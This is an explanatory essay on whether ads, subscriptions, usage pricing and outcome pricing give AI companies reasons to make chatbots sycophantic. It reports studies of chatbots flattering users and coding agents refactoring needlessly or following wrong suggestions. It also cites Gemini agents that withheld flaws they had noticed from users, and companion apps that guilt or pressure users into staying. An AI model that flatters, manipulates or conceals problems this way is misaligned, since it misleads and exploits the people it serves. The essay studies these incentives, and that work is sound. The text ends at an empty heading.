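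Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods saw more ads. For each extra $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2%, so an extra $10,000 would lower them by about 18%. The researchers found no significant difference by race, but their sample was too small to rule one out. They also could not tell why income mattered. Advertisers may have targeted poorer areas, or the accounts' conversations may have differed. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), written by three of the researchers, discusses who sees the ads.

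The ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers. That fits OpenAI's promise, although an answer can favour an advertiser even when the ad is separate. SE Ranking offers slightly stronger evidence. In 96% of the cases where ChatGPT showed an ad, the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source, though an answer could still recommend a brand without citing it. Neither study measured sycophancy, but the audit's method could easily be extended to do so.

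### A test that would settle more

ChatGPT lets free users turn ads off, so researchers could fairly test whether ads make it more flattering. They could open several hundred free accounts, turn ads off in a random half, and hold the same scripted conversations on all of them. Comparing free accounts with Plus accounts would be less informative, because the plans may differ in their models, memory and limits as well as their ads.

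The scripts should change what the user wants to hear while keeping the facts the same, for example by saying that the user wrote a weak story in half the conversations and that a rival wrote the same story in the rest. Others could describe a quarrel from either side, or press a false claim about a product. Raters who don't know which accounts had ads would then score the answers. If about half the answers were sycophantic without ads, detecting a rise of five percentage points would take roughly 1,600 conversations in each group, or somewhat more if answers from the same account resembled each other. The audit of ChatGPT's ads ran about forty times as many conversations in total.

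The researchers would have to use the ordinary website or app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns that API tests may not reflect the chatbot people use. It cites earlier work in which the same prompt got different answers in real users' accounts, because ChatGPT and Gemini adapt to the user.

A difference in flattery between accounts with and without ads would be strong evidence against OpenAI's promise that ads do not affect answers. Finding no difference would support that promise, but advertising could still have made the chatbot more flattering. If OpenAI chose a more flattering model for everyone because it brought in more ad revenue, all accounts would receive the same flattery, including those of subscribers who have never seen an ad.

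Only OpenAI's own records could show that slower effect. For each model version it considered before and after February 2026, the company would need to disclose how sycophantic the version was, how it affected retention and ad revenue, and whether the company released it. If ads had changed OpenAI's choices, the released versions would have become more sycophantic relative to the rejected ones after February, and the ad revenue forecasts would help explain why.

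## Do subscriptions protect users from flattery?

A subscription removes one reason to flatter users, because a company that charges a flat fee earns nothing from an extra message. But the company still needs people to renew, and they may do so because they find the chatbot useful, have grown attached to it, or have forgotten that they are paying.

### The case for a flat fee

In August 2025, when ChatGPT had no ads, its head Nick Turley defended subscriptions in Heath's interview *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*. He said OpenAI had no particular incentive to maximise the time people spent in ChatGPT, because they could use it free and subscribe if they liked it. OpenAI had also begun to show notifications to people who used ChatGPT to extremes. Under a flat fee, these notifications can save the company money. A columnist in The Japan Times similarly argues that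 charging about $20 a month for a chatbot leads companies to make it as useful as possible.

This argument works best for people who pay for help with their work, but it depends on how soon they discover a problem. A programmer finds out within minutes that her code doesn't run, and if the chatbot praised it, she has a reason to cancel. The founder of a start-up may need a year to discover that the business plan his chatbot praised was bad, and by then he has paid $240 in subscription fees.

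### The case against

Subscriptions reward companies for whatever keeps people paying, including attachment to the chatbot. They also give companies a reason to care about people who don't pay yet. Turley told Heath that ChatGPT had about 20 million subscribers and 700 million weekly users, so about 3% were paying. He described the free users as a "funnel" for paid plans, which works only if they keep coming back.

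Turley's claim about incentives was also narrower than it sounds. It covered only time spent, but the memo linked to his "Code Orange" two months later set a target for daily users.

A company can also sell access to a particular model through its expensive plans. If people have become fond of the model's personality, the company can charge them to keep using it. OpenAI came close to doing this with GPT-4o, although it doesn't seem to have planned to.

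### The removal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and withdrew several older models, including GPT-4o, from the app. Willison (2025) notes in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI gave no notice period. Old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent, though developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. Turley told Heath that OpenAI did this to spare ordinary users a confusing choice between models, not to save money, and that the $200-a-month Pro plan had kept the old ones.

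Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work; some did both. One user, who had named the chatbot, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others had built a creative business around the model or objected that they had paid for a choice and lost it.

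Sam Altman gave way within a day, promising to return GPT-4o to subscribers on the $20 Plus plan. He said OpenAI would watch how much they used it when deciding how long to keep it. By 12 August all paying users could select it again, including those on business and university plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Free users did not get it back. Another older model, GPT-4.5, was available only on the Pro plan because, Altman said, "it costs a lot of GPUs", the chips that run the models.

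It isn't clear that lost revenue forced OpenAI to restore GPT-4o. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) links the decision to cancellations, but OpenAI has not published how many people cancelled. Turley said usage was still growing four days after the launch. He told Heath he restored the model anyway because the data might not capture how the most committed users felt, and because managing a product by short-term metrics can ruin it. A company that depends on renewals has good reason to think this way, since unhappy subscribers may not cancel until later.

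### Why OpenAI retired it anyway

Subscribers got GPT-4o back, but Turley confirmed in late September that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Subscribers who used GPT-4o for companionship could therefore lose access to it when they most wanted it.

In October Altman said that GPT-4o was harming some users but would stay available to paying adults for the time being. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it was doing so because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and because newer models now had warmer personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

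Safety was another reason for retiring GPT-4o, according to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by To Vima. Officials said in internal meetings that they had struggled to contain the model's potential for harm. A California judge had recently consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered breakdowns, and in at least one case killed someone else. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, many of them to save the model, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

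The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity with subscribers, because only people paying at least $20 a month could choose it, and they had to select it again for each new chat. Sources' *OpenAI’s 4o Valentine’s breakup* applies the percentage to more than 800 million weekly users and gets roughly 800,000 people. That would be nearly 2% of the 44 million Plus subscribers in 2025. If all 800,000 had cancelled a $20 plan, OpenAI would have lost about $190 million a year, or 1.5% of its 2025 revenue. The number of GPT-4o users could be smaller if OpenAI calculated its percentage from daily users.

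Subscribers' attachment to GPT-4o was enough to bring it back for six months, but not to keep it available once OpenAI faced lawsuits and few people were using it. Their attachment may have had a more lasting effect on other models. OpenAI says feedback from Plus and Pro users directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which far more people used. However, a warmer model doesn't necessarily flatter more.

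### Were people paying for flattery?

Subscribers to GPT-4o paid for the whole model, including its warmth, writing style, familiarity and tendency to agree. Some fans valued the validation, telling the *Journal* that the model could affirm their feelings when they needed it. One former therapist said it made her feel understood and more confident. But some comments in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English reactions, are complaints about GPT-5's reasoning and uneven performance.

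In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Yiwen Wu (2026) used a language model to sort a much larger set of #keep4o posts, written between August 2025 and March 2026. Almost 23,000 of them gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and some gave two. Of these posts, 37% cited trust, emotional support or an existing relationship, 31% cited the model's style or the quality of its responses, 29% appealed to users' rights, and about 28% said nothing else was an adequate replacement. Wu had no category for agreement or praise, so the study can't show how many people wanted to keep GPT-4o because it flattered them.

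Sales figures are inconclusive too. Wu cites estimates by the research firm Appfigures that ChatGPT's mobile app revenue rose 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024. But that was almost a year before the update that became notorious for flattery, and people were paying to try a new model.

The protesters are also weak evidence about typical subscribers. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and some of those users may not have been subscribers. Even if all 6,270 were, they would have made up about 0.03% of ChatGPT's subscribers in August 2025. The hashtag selected for people who wanted GPT-4o back. Altman told reporters that only "a very small percentage" of users had such relationships with models, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. He had an interest in playing the problem down, but the usage figures at the model's retirement are consistent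 with what he said.

August 2025 offered a better test of willingness to pay, because free users had to upgrade to get GPT-4o back. OpenAI could count how many upgraded in the following weeks, how many of them mostly used GPT-4o, and how many cancelled after the model was retired. Comparing their conversations with those of other subscribers would help show whether they paid for validation or for help with their writing. OpenAI has not published any such analysis.

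### Who cancels

Most paying ChatGPT users keep their subscriptions for many months. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* uses email receipts to track American consumers who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Of those who weren't also paying for Claude, 80.4% were still subscribed six months later, equivalent to losing about 3.6% a month. The method can miss some cancellations, so the true monthly loss may be higher. Older card data in Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention* suggest a similar rate. ChatGPT kept 74% of its paying customers three quarters later, while most other AI tools kept 20% to 40%.

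YipitData found that among people paying for both ChatGPT and Claude, 72.5% were still paying for ChatGPT six months later. A quarter had kept only Claude, and 5% had kept only ChatGPT. So a subscriber with an alternative is more likely to leave, which should make companies worry about giving bad answers. But YipitData didn't ask people why they left, and they may have wanted better code, a different personality or one fewer bill.

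GPT-4o's retirement fell within these six months, but an average over the whole period can't isolate its effect. That February, OpenAI also agreed to supply models to the US Department of Defense. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app then rose 295% from the previous day, according to figures in Engadget's *How to cancel your ChatGPT subscription (and why you might want to)*. Deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription, but some people probably did both. So even a clear jump in February's cancellations would not prove that subscribers left because they had lost a flattering model.

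### Paying for something you have forgotten

People can also stay subscribed without using a service. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, measured this at ten large American services, including newspapers and entertainment, using payment-card records from 2017 to 2021. They looked at what happened when a bank replaced a subscriber's expired or missing card. A subscription normally renews automatically, but after a replacement it usually ends unless the customer enters the new card details.

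Around the time a subscriber's payment card was replaced, the share of original subscribers who remained fell by about 8 percentage points a month, compared with 2 points in other months. Many people had apparently been paying for subscriptions they didn't value enough to enter a new card number.

Einav and colleagues then estimated how much revenue this inertia brings in. In their first model, subscribers remember to consider whether they still want the service in only 18% of months on average. At that rate, someone who permanently stops wanting a $20 plan pays for about four and a half more months, or $91. Forgetting raises the services' revenue by 87% on average, compared with what they would earn if everyone decided afresh each month. The increase ranges from 14% at one service to 230% at another, where forgetting lengthens subscriptions from 3.9 months to 14.2.

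The second model assumes that people remember but find cancelling a nuisance, and it gives an average increase of 120%. The researchers can't tell from the records which explanation is right, but they think forgetting is probably more important. Both estimates assume that prices and the number of people who sign up stay fixed, but people who expect to forget may never subscribe, which would make the gain smaller.

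These figures come from services other than chatbots, and companies don't publish how many chatbot subscribers are inactive. But inactive subscribers are even more valuable when each answer costs the company money. In the invented example of a $20 plan, a subscriber who sends no messages leaves the company the full $20 a month instead of $14. The company earns this without the subscriber depending on the chatbot, so it doesn't need to flatter them and may do best by not reminding them that they are paying.

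Inertia also makes retention harder to interpret. A six-month retention rate of 80% could include satisfied programmers, lonely people who talk to the chatbot every night and people who have not opened the app in months. Subscribers who rarely consider cancelling will not leave soon after a flattering answer misleads them, but for the same reason, flattery will rarely persuade them to renew.

### Limits and cheaper plans

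A company that charges a flat fee has reason to restrict heavy use, but it can relax the limits to keep customers happy. Willison recorded that Altman doubled the GPT-5 limits for Plus subscribers during the protest over GPT-4o. Platformer reports that OpenAI also raised paying users' limits on its reasoning models, which need more computing power. If the most expensive models have the tightest limits, someone solving hard technical problems will reach a limit sooner than someone seeking reassurance from a faster, cheaper model. OpenAI doesn't publish what its heaviest subscribers cost, so outsiders can't tell whether it loses money on people who use ChatGPT as a companion.

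The $20 subscriber may also become less typical. In April 2026 OpenAI was projecting that Plus would shrink from 44 million subscribers to about 9 million within the year and that the cheaper Go plan would grow from 3 million to 112 million, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI forecasts 80% drop in ChatGPT Plus as cheaper tier takes over* (2026). More than nine in ten subscribers to these two plans would then see ads, which could make longer conversations profitable again.

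### When an employer pays

An employer is less likely than a personal subscriber to pay for flattery. A firm with 100 employees on ChatGPT's Team plan, at $30 per person per month, pays $36,000 a year, and one manager can cancel the whole plan if the chatbot's mistakes cost the firm more than the chatbot saves. An employee who has grown attached to the chatbot has little say in that decision. One post in Lai's study came from someone who had lost a companion called Solace and was "stuck on a teams account" without GPT-4o.

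OpenAI also treats business customers and consumers differently when it withdraws a model. Turley said business customers already had some warning of such changes before the GPT-4o protest, while consumers had none. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, employers and universities can turn on some older models for a limited time while they adapt their work. This protects a firm's working methods, but employees can keep using a model whose personality they like only if their employer turns it on.

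There is little evidence about whether employers punish flattery. The Information cites data from Ramp, a payments company, showing that the share of its corporate customers that paid for AI fell from 42.5% to 42% in a month. Ramp's economist said that more companies were cancelling chatbot subscriptions while spending on APIs continued to rise. Some of these companies may have been switching from subscriptions to APIs.

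Whether an employer's subscription protects users from flattery depends largely on how the employer judges the chatbot. A manager who checks how many reports need correcting will notice when the chatbot approves bad drafts, but one who renews because staff log in every day and say they like it may be paying for flattery.

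## What does charging by use reward?

A company that charges by use earns more when its customers use more, even if the extra use doesn't help them. Flattery can cause wasted use, for example when a coding tool praises a bad plan and then carries it out. But bills can also grow without flattery, and some kinds of flattery reduce them.

### From a request to a bill

Model suppliers charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Text that the model has already read and the supplier has cached costs $0.20 per million tokens.

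Suppose a shop owner asks an agent running on this model to speed up her website's checkout page. An agent works through a task in steps, such as opening files, changing code and running tests. At each step it usually sends the model the whole record of the job so far. Her request and code come to 20,000 tokens, each step adds 2,500 tokens to the record, and the model writes 500 tokens per step. After 20 steps, her bill looks like this, leaving out any fee for storing text in the cache:

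| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 67,500 | $8 | $0.54 |
| Input read again from the cache | 807,500 | $0.20 | $0.16 |
| Output | 10,000 | $40 | $0.40 |
| Total | 885,000 | | $1.10 |

Ten needless steps would raise the bill to $1.66. Without the supplier's cache, they would raise it from $7.40 to $14.10. A 50-token compliment on her plan costs a fifth of a cent, so the supplier earns almost nothing from the praise itself but may earn a good deal from the work that follows it.

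Some suppliers charge for more than tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions a fee per call for tools such as search, so an agent that searches more often can cost more even if it writes no more. Other companies sell credits, which customers buy in advance and spend at rates the seller sets. If a credit costs 10 cents, the checkout job uses 11. Credits are still usage pricing, but they make the cost of an extra step harder to see. With a fixed price per agent task, if the shop owner pays $2 however many steps the job takes, the seller bears the cost of the ten needless ones.

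### Length is not flattery

Token pricing rewards longer answers, extra steps, follow-up questions and repeat use. Flattery is most likely to increase repeat use, since people in several experiments were more willing to return to a chatbot that took their side. Flattery doesn't reliably make answers longer.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) examined 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit users whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 124 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. This makes sense, because telling people they did nothing wrong takes fewer words than explaining what they did wrong.

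Other measurements are mixed. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports a weak positive correlation between length and sycophancy (0.178 on a scale from −1 to 1) across 1,200 replies from Gemini models. But when users were looking for praise, the most sycophantic replies tended to be short and effusive. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), neutral replies averaged 454 tokens and the most sycophantic ones 370. At Fable's price, the average sycophantic reply would bring in about a third of a cent less than the neutral one. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) finds no consistent link between sycophantic answers and the length of the reasoning a model writes before answering.

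Shortening answers doesn't necessarily reduce sycophancy either. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised a small model for length during training, its average reply fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but its sycophancy didn't change significantly. Its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. A customer who demands brief answers may save money but get more mistakes and still be flattered.

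### When an agent goes along with a bad plan

An agent that does unnecessary work because the user wants it is being sycophantic, and under usage-based pricing it also increases the bill. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, gave two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, 60 programs that were already tidy. A simulated novice asked ten times for more refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) but never said what needed improving.

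The agents left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 turns, although most of the measurable improvement came in the first turn. On the 50 shorter programs, the models changed, on average, between 8 and 31 times the program's original length before first leaving it alone. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped earliest, after about three requests. When the user kept asking, it started again and changed nearly seven times the original length.

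Jiang and colleagues did not measure the bills, but under token pricing customers would normally pay for every edit. They designed their simulated user to be demanding, and some customers may want an agent that does as they ask. The experiment doesn't show that token pricing caused the behaviour, since suppliers offer many of the same models to subscribers for a flat fee.

Going along with a user doesn't always lengthen a job. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) added plausible but wrong suggestions to tasks from six existing tests. Most scores fell, with the largest drop from 67% to 36% on a set of command-line tasks, but the agents took almost the same number of turns as before. They followed the bad advice instead of doing the right work, rather than doing both.

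The additional cost may come later, when the customer has to pay for the job again. Suppose the shop owner thinks large photographs are slowing her checkout page, but the real cause is a faulty database query. If the agent praises her idea and shrinks the photographs, she pays $1.10 for a page that is still slow, and about $1.10 more to fix it after she discovers the mistake. Raising the objection at the start would add about 3 cents to the first bill. A useful follow-up question would cost about the same, so discouraging questions to save tokens could be expensive.

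In the customer-service part of the *XYEval* experiments, when Gemini agents identified the flaw in the user's request in their private reasoning, they failed to mention it to the user in 23% to 34% of cases.

Flattery can also reduce the bill. If the shop owner says her new code needs no testing and the agent agrees, the agent skips several steps and the supplier earns less. An agent that tests everything twice and explains each doubt at length costs more without flattering her.

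Longer exchanges do give a model more chances to yield to the user. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six older models whether hotel reviews were genuine, then contradicted their answers. The paper reports that accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 percentage points, but its counts of changed answers imply a fall of about 13 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The models also had no tools to check their answers, unlike a coding agent that can run tests.

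### Tokens the customer cannot count

A supplier can also charge for tokens the model never produced. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A dishonest supplier could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word. The customer sees only the text and the reported count, so they can't tell which tokens the model generated.

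One safeguard would be to make suppliers disclose how likely the model was to choose each token, since an odd split would then look suspicious. The researchers prove that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a dishonest supplier can overcharge without finding the longest one. The researchers' simple program splits some tokens, checks whether the result is plausible, and reports the true count if it isn't. With one small Llama model, it overcharged customers by up to 11.2% when the settings allowed very unlikely tokens, and by 0.28% when they were stricter. The extra revenue exceeded the cost of the check.

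The proposed remedy is to charge by the character. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that, if a supplier's charge is the sum of separate prices for each part of the text, only prices based on characters remove the incentive to misreport tokens. A supplier can keep its average profit margin by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character. If a token averages four characters, $40 per million tokens becomes $10 per million characters, and "Damascus" costs the same however the supplier splits it into tokens. Some answers would become unprofitable, especially in languages where tokens contain fewer characters.

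Independent audits could help too. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), an auditor with access to the model needed only about 70 queries to detect a supplier that misreported tokens.

Neither paper shows that any real supplier does this, and the practice has nothing to do with sycophancy because the answer stays the same. Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that charging by the character would not stop suppliers from making their models wordier.

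There is some evidence that suppliers lengthen answers. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited 15 real services and found behaviour consistent with hidden padding in seven. Its definition of padding includes any undisclosed change that lengthens answers, even one meant to improve them, so a flagged service isn't necessarily cheating. In the researchers' own experiments, padding made answers more than ten times longer while accuracy fell by only about two percentage points, so a customer who checks only whether answers are right could easily miss the padding. The researchers did not test whether padded answers were more sycophantic.

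### What keeps the bill down

The shop owner can see her bill, and she may use the agent less if it costs too much. But she can learn little about waste from one bill. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. The most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest run of the same model on the same problem, and some runs used 30 times as many tokens as others. Ten wasted steps, which add about 50% to the shop owner's bill, could therefore look like ordinary variation. But *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a smaller spread, of about 1.34 times, when an agent repeats identical instructions.

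A firm that runs thousands of jobs can average out this variation and compare suppliers by cost per successful job. Bai and colleagues found that on the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5. They also found that spending more did not reliably improve results. Accuracy peaked at moderate cost, and in the expensive runs the models often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. A professional buyer can use these figures to decide whether to switch suppliers.

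The difference in price can be large. The tokens in the checkout job would cost 40 cents instead of $1.10 at OpenAI's listed rates for GPT-6 Sol, which costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra. Competition may also be pushing prices down, since Anthropic charges 20% less per input and output token for Fable 5.2 than for the previous version.

Software tests are another safeguard, because broken code can fail them whatever the agent says about it. In one *XYEval* experiment, agents had orders always to follow the user's wrong suggestion about a bug, but they still solved between 50% and 61% of the problems because running tests helped them correct the mistake. There is no such test for advice about a marriage, or for much of the advice in a business plan.

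These studies measure tokens, obedience or success at tasks, but none measures all three along with customer satisfaction. So it is unclear whether customers give less work to an agent that goes along with their bad ideas, or like it enough to give it more.

### When an app developer pays the bill

These restraints weaken when the person who pays for the tokens isn't the person who reads the answers. Many developers buy access to a model and build their own chatbot on it. They see the bill, but judge the model by how it affects their app's revenue.

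A hypothetical astrology app earns 2 cents a message from advertising and pays its model supplier 1 cent a message. The developer adds hidden instructions to flatter users, and the average conversation grows from 20 messages to 30. The developer's profit per conversation rises from 20 cents to 30, and so does the supplier's revenue. The supplier has not trained its model to flatter anyone and may not know about the instructions, but it earns money from the extra messages they produce.

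Users of a horoscope app don't see a token bill, and no software test can show that a horoscope was wrong. The developer may run careful tests, but will probably measure return visits and ad revenue. If flattery improves those figures, the developer has a reason to choose the more flattering model.

Like other subscription sellers, an app that sells emotional attachment for a flat monthly fee has a reason to limit use, because extra use raises its costs but not its revenue. Short, affectionate replies therefore suit it. A high token price will shorten those replies before it makes them less flattering. Charging for messages or selling virtual coins can remove even a companion app's reason to limit use.

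It isn't clear how much suppliers earn from apps like these. Business customers, including those who use the models for coding, probably matter far more to Anthropic and OpenAI, and many of them can check whether the work is good. A supplier could also forbid developers from encouraging dependence, but enforcing the rule would reduce its sales.

### Paying for a result

Under outcome-based pricing, a customer pays only when the agent achieves a defined result. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, charges businesses $0.99 for each conversation that Fin resolves, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. Intercom charges at most once per conversation, so extra answers add to its costs without increasing its revenue, and miscounting tokens wouldn't increase revenue either.

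Charging per resolution removes the incentive to pad, but the definition of a resolution creates another incentive. Intercom counts a problem as resolved if the customer confirms it, or simply leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. A frustrated customer who gives up counts as resolved, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, but may not if the customer telephones instead.

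Intercom doesn't charge when Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies. That is fair to the business using Fin, but it rewards guessing. If one customer in five leaves silently after Fin's first message, then for every 100 conversations Intercom earns $19.80 from those customers if Fin gave them an answer, and nothing if it asked a clarifying question.

Sycophancy could increase revenue here if it ends conversations. Telling an angry customer that he is right and his refund is on its way may satisfy him for the moment, whether or not the refund arrives. But the pricing discourages one way of giving in to customers, because Intercom would earn nothing if a customer demanded a transfer to a person and got it. In an example from the *XYEval* experiments, an agent correctly refused compensation for a completed flight, then transferred the customer to a person when he asked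 whether it was calling him a liar.

The sales prices give a stronger reason to be agreeable. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin decides that a potential customer meets the business's criteria, and $0.99 when it decides that the person doesn't. The business sets the criteria, but Intercom earns about ten times as much if Fin interprets them generously and qualifies the person.

In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, an Intercom manager argues that businesses can review what Fin resolved and judge the value themselves. Transcripts may not be enough, though, because a customer who gave up can look the same as one who was satisfied. Contacting a sample of those who left without replying would be a better check. If 15 of every 100 billed conversations left the problem unsolved, the business would be paying $1.16 for each one that Fin solved. No public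 study appears to have compared how sycophantic the same agent is under outcome and token pricing.

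## What do companion apps show about paid attachment?

Some users of companion apps clearly pay for attachment to a chatbot. But most of these apps combine subscriptions with one-off purchases, and some also carry advertising, so it is hard to tell which chatbot behavior each source of revenue rewards.

Some users are paying partly for validation. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. One woman turned to her companion more often because she could count on him to tell her that she was right and her boyfriend was wrong. An autistic man's companion claimed to be autistic too, with a family who hated it. He said that being able to relate to each other helped his mental health, and that the $40 he paid was worth it. These accounts come closer than most evidence to showing someone pay for validation,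 but they are from only a few people, and some of the 16 had already posted about their relationships online.

### What is free and what costs money

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) tested five of the most popular companion apps in November 2025: Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. Following a script, one researcher signed up to each app, explored it without paying, bought some in-app currency and a subscription, and went through the steps to cancel. Team members then watched recordings of these sessions and noted every dark pattern, meaning a design that benefits the company at the user's expense.

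All five apps let new users start chatting before paying. The apps often asked for money after a user tried to use a feature. Paradot told the researcher that the character was forming memories, then offered an upgrade when the researcher clicked to read them. Linky put its free daily coins on the subscription page, so anyone collecting them would see the plans again. HiWaifu played a full-screen video ad each time the researcher opened a chat.

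Every app had its own currency, which left users with odd amounts they could spend only by coming back. Linky, Paradot and Replika also gave the relationship a level, which rose with use and unlocked features such as greater "intimacy".

The team recorded 276 dark patterns across the five apps. Missing or misleading information accounted for 87, and skewed choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X, accounted for 100. The other 89 fitted neither description. Totals per app ranged only from 50 on Nomi to 63 on Replika. These totals can't be used to rank the apps by harm, because a small close button counts as much as a gambling game, but they show that all five push hard for money or attention.

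Replika's prices suggest that a company doesn't always gain from attachment. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that basic conversation was free in 2024. A subscription, which let users make the chatbot their partner or spouse and talk to it by voice, cost $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. Lifetime subscribers pay the equivalent of 15 months on the monthly plan and then bring in no more subscription revenue, while every answer still costs the company money. In a survey of 101 Replika users, those with lifetime plans felt closer to their companions than those who paid by the month or year. Some of the most attached customers may therefore be worth very little to the company after they pay, unless they buy extras such as clothes for the character.

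### When a user says goodbye

People often end a chat by closing the app, but some say goodbye first, which gives the chatbot a chance to persuade them to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions. More than half of the longest conversations included a farewell.

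The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. After four exchanges it sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified the replies, 200 from each app. On five of the apps, the chatbots pressed the user to stay in 37% of replies. Most often, they suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies they implied that leaving would hurt them, demanded an answer, hinted at something interesting to come or described physically holding the user back. On the sixth app, Flourish, the chatbot did none of this.

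If 12% of conversations include a goodbye and apps respond to 37% of goodbyes with pressure, the pressure affects only about 4% of conversations. It would mostly affect people who chat for a long time, since they say goodbye more often.

Companions can beg users to stay without flattering them, and can be openly unpleasant. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a companion that called her an idiot, objected to her dress and threatened suicide when she tried to break up with it. A company could remove all sycophancy from its chatbot and still encourage dependence in this way.

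### Staying longer without enjoying it

To test whether the pressure works, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five replies taken from the real apps. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

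| Reply to the goodbye | Time stayed afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claiming to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

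All five replies kept people longer, but enjoyment didn't explain the effect. The hint worked by making people curious. Several of the other replies made people angry, and angry people wrote more messages without staying longer, which would fit with them telling the chatbot off as they left. In 250 conversations where people answered a manipulative reply, three-quarters of them repeated that they were leaving and 43% were polite about it; one offered to come back after eight that evening.

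In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15. It raised curiosity but did not change enjoyment.

In the experiments, guilt did not explain why participants stayed, possibly because they had only just met Jessie. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises an analysis of 582 Reddit posts in which Replika users felt that the chatbot had needs they had to look after. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants began to doubt her decision to delete her companion when it said goodbye. The experiments probably understate the effect of guilt in relationships that have lasted for months.

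The crudest tactics could drive customers away. People who read that a chatbot has grabbed the user's arm are much more likely to consider quitting and to warn others about the app. The hint is more worrying because it kept people longest and did not measurably increase their intention to quit, even though they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. Competition may therefore lead companies to drop the clingy tactics but keep the subtler hint.

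The immediate gain is small. In the earlier invented example, the three or four extra messages the hint produces would earn the advertising company about 3 cents and cost the subscription company about 7. Extra messages matter more when an app limits free messages. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that arguments with her AI boyfriend quickly used up her daily allowance, and she then had to pay to continue making up with him.

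### What a company can change or take away

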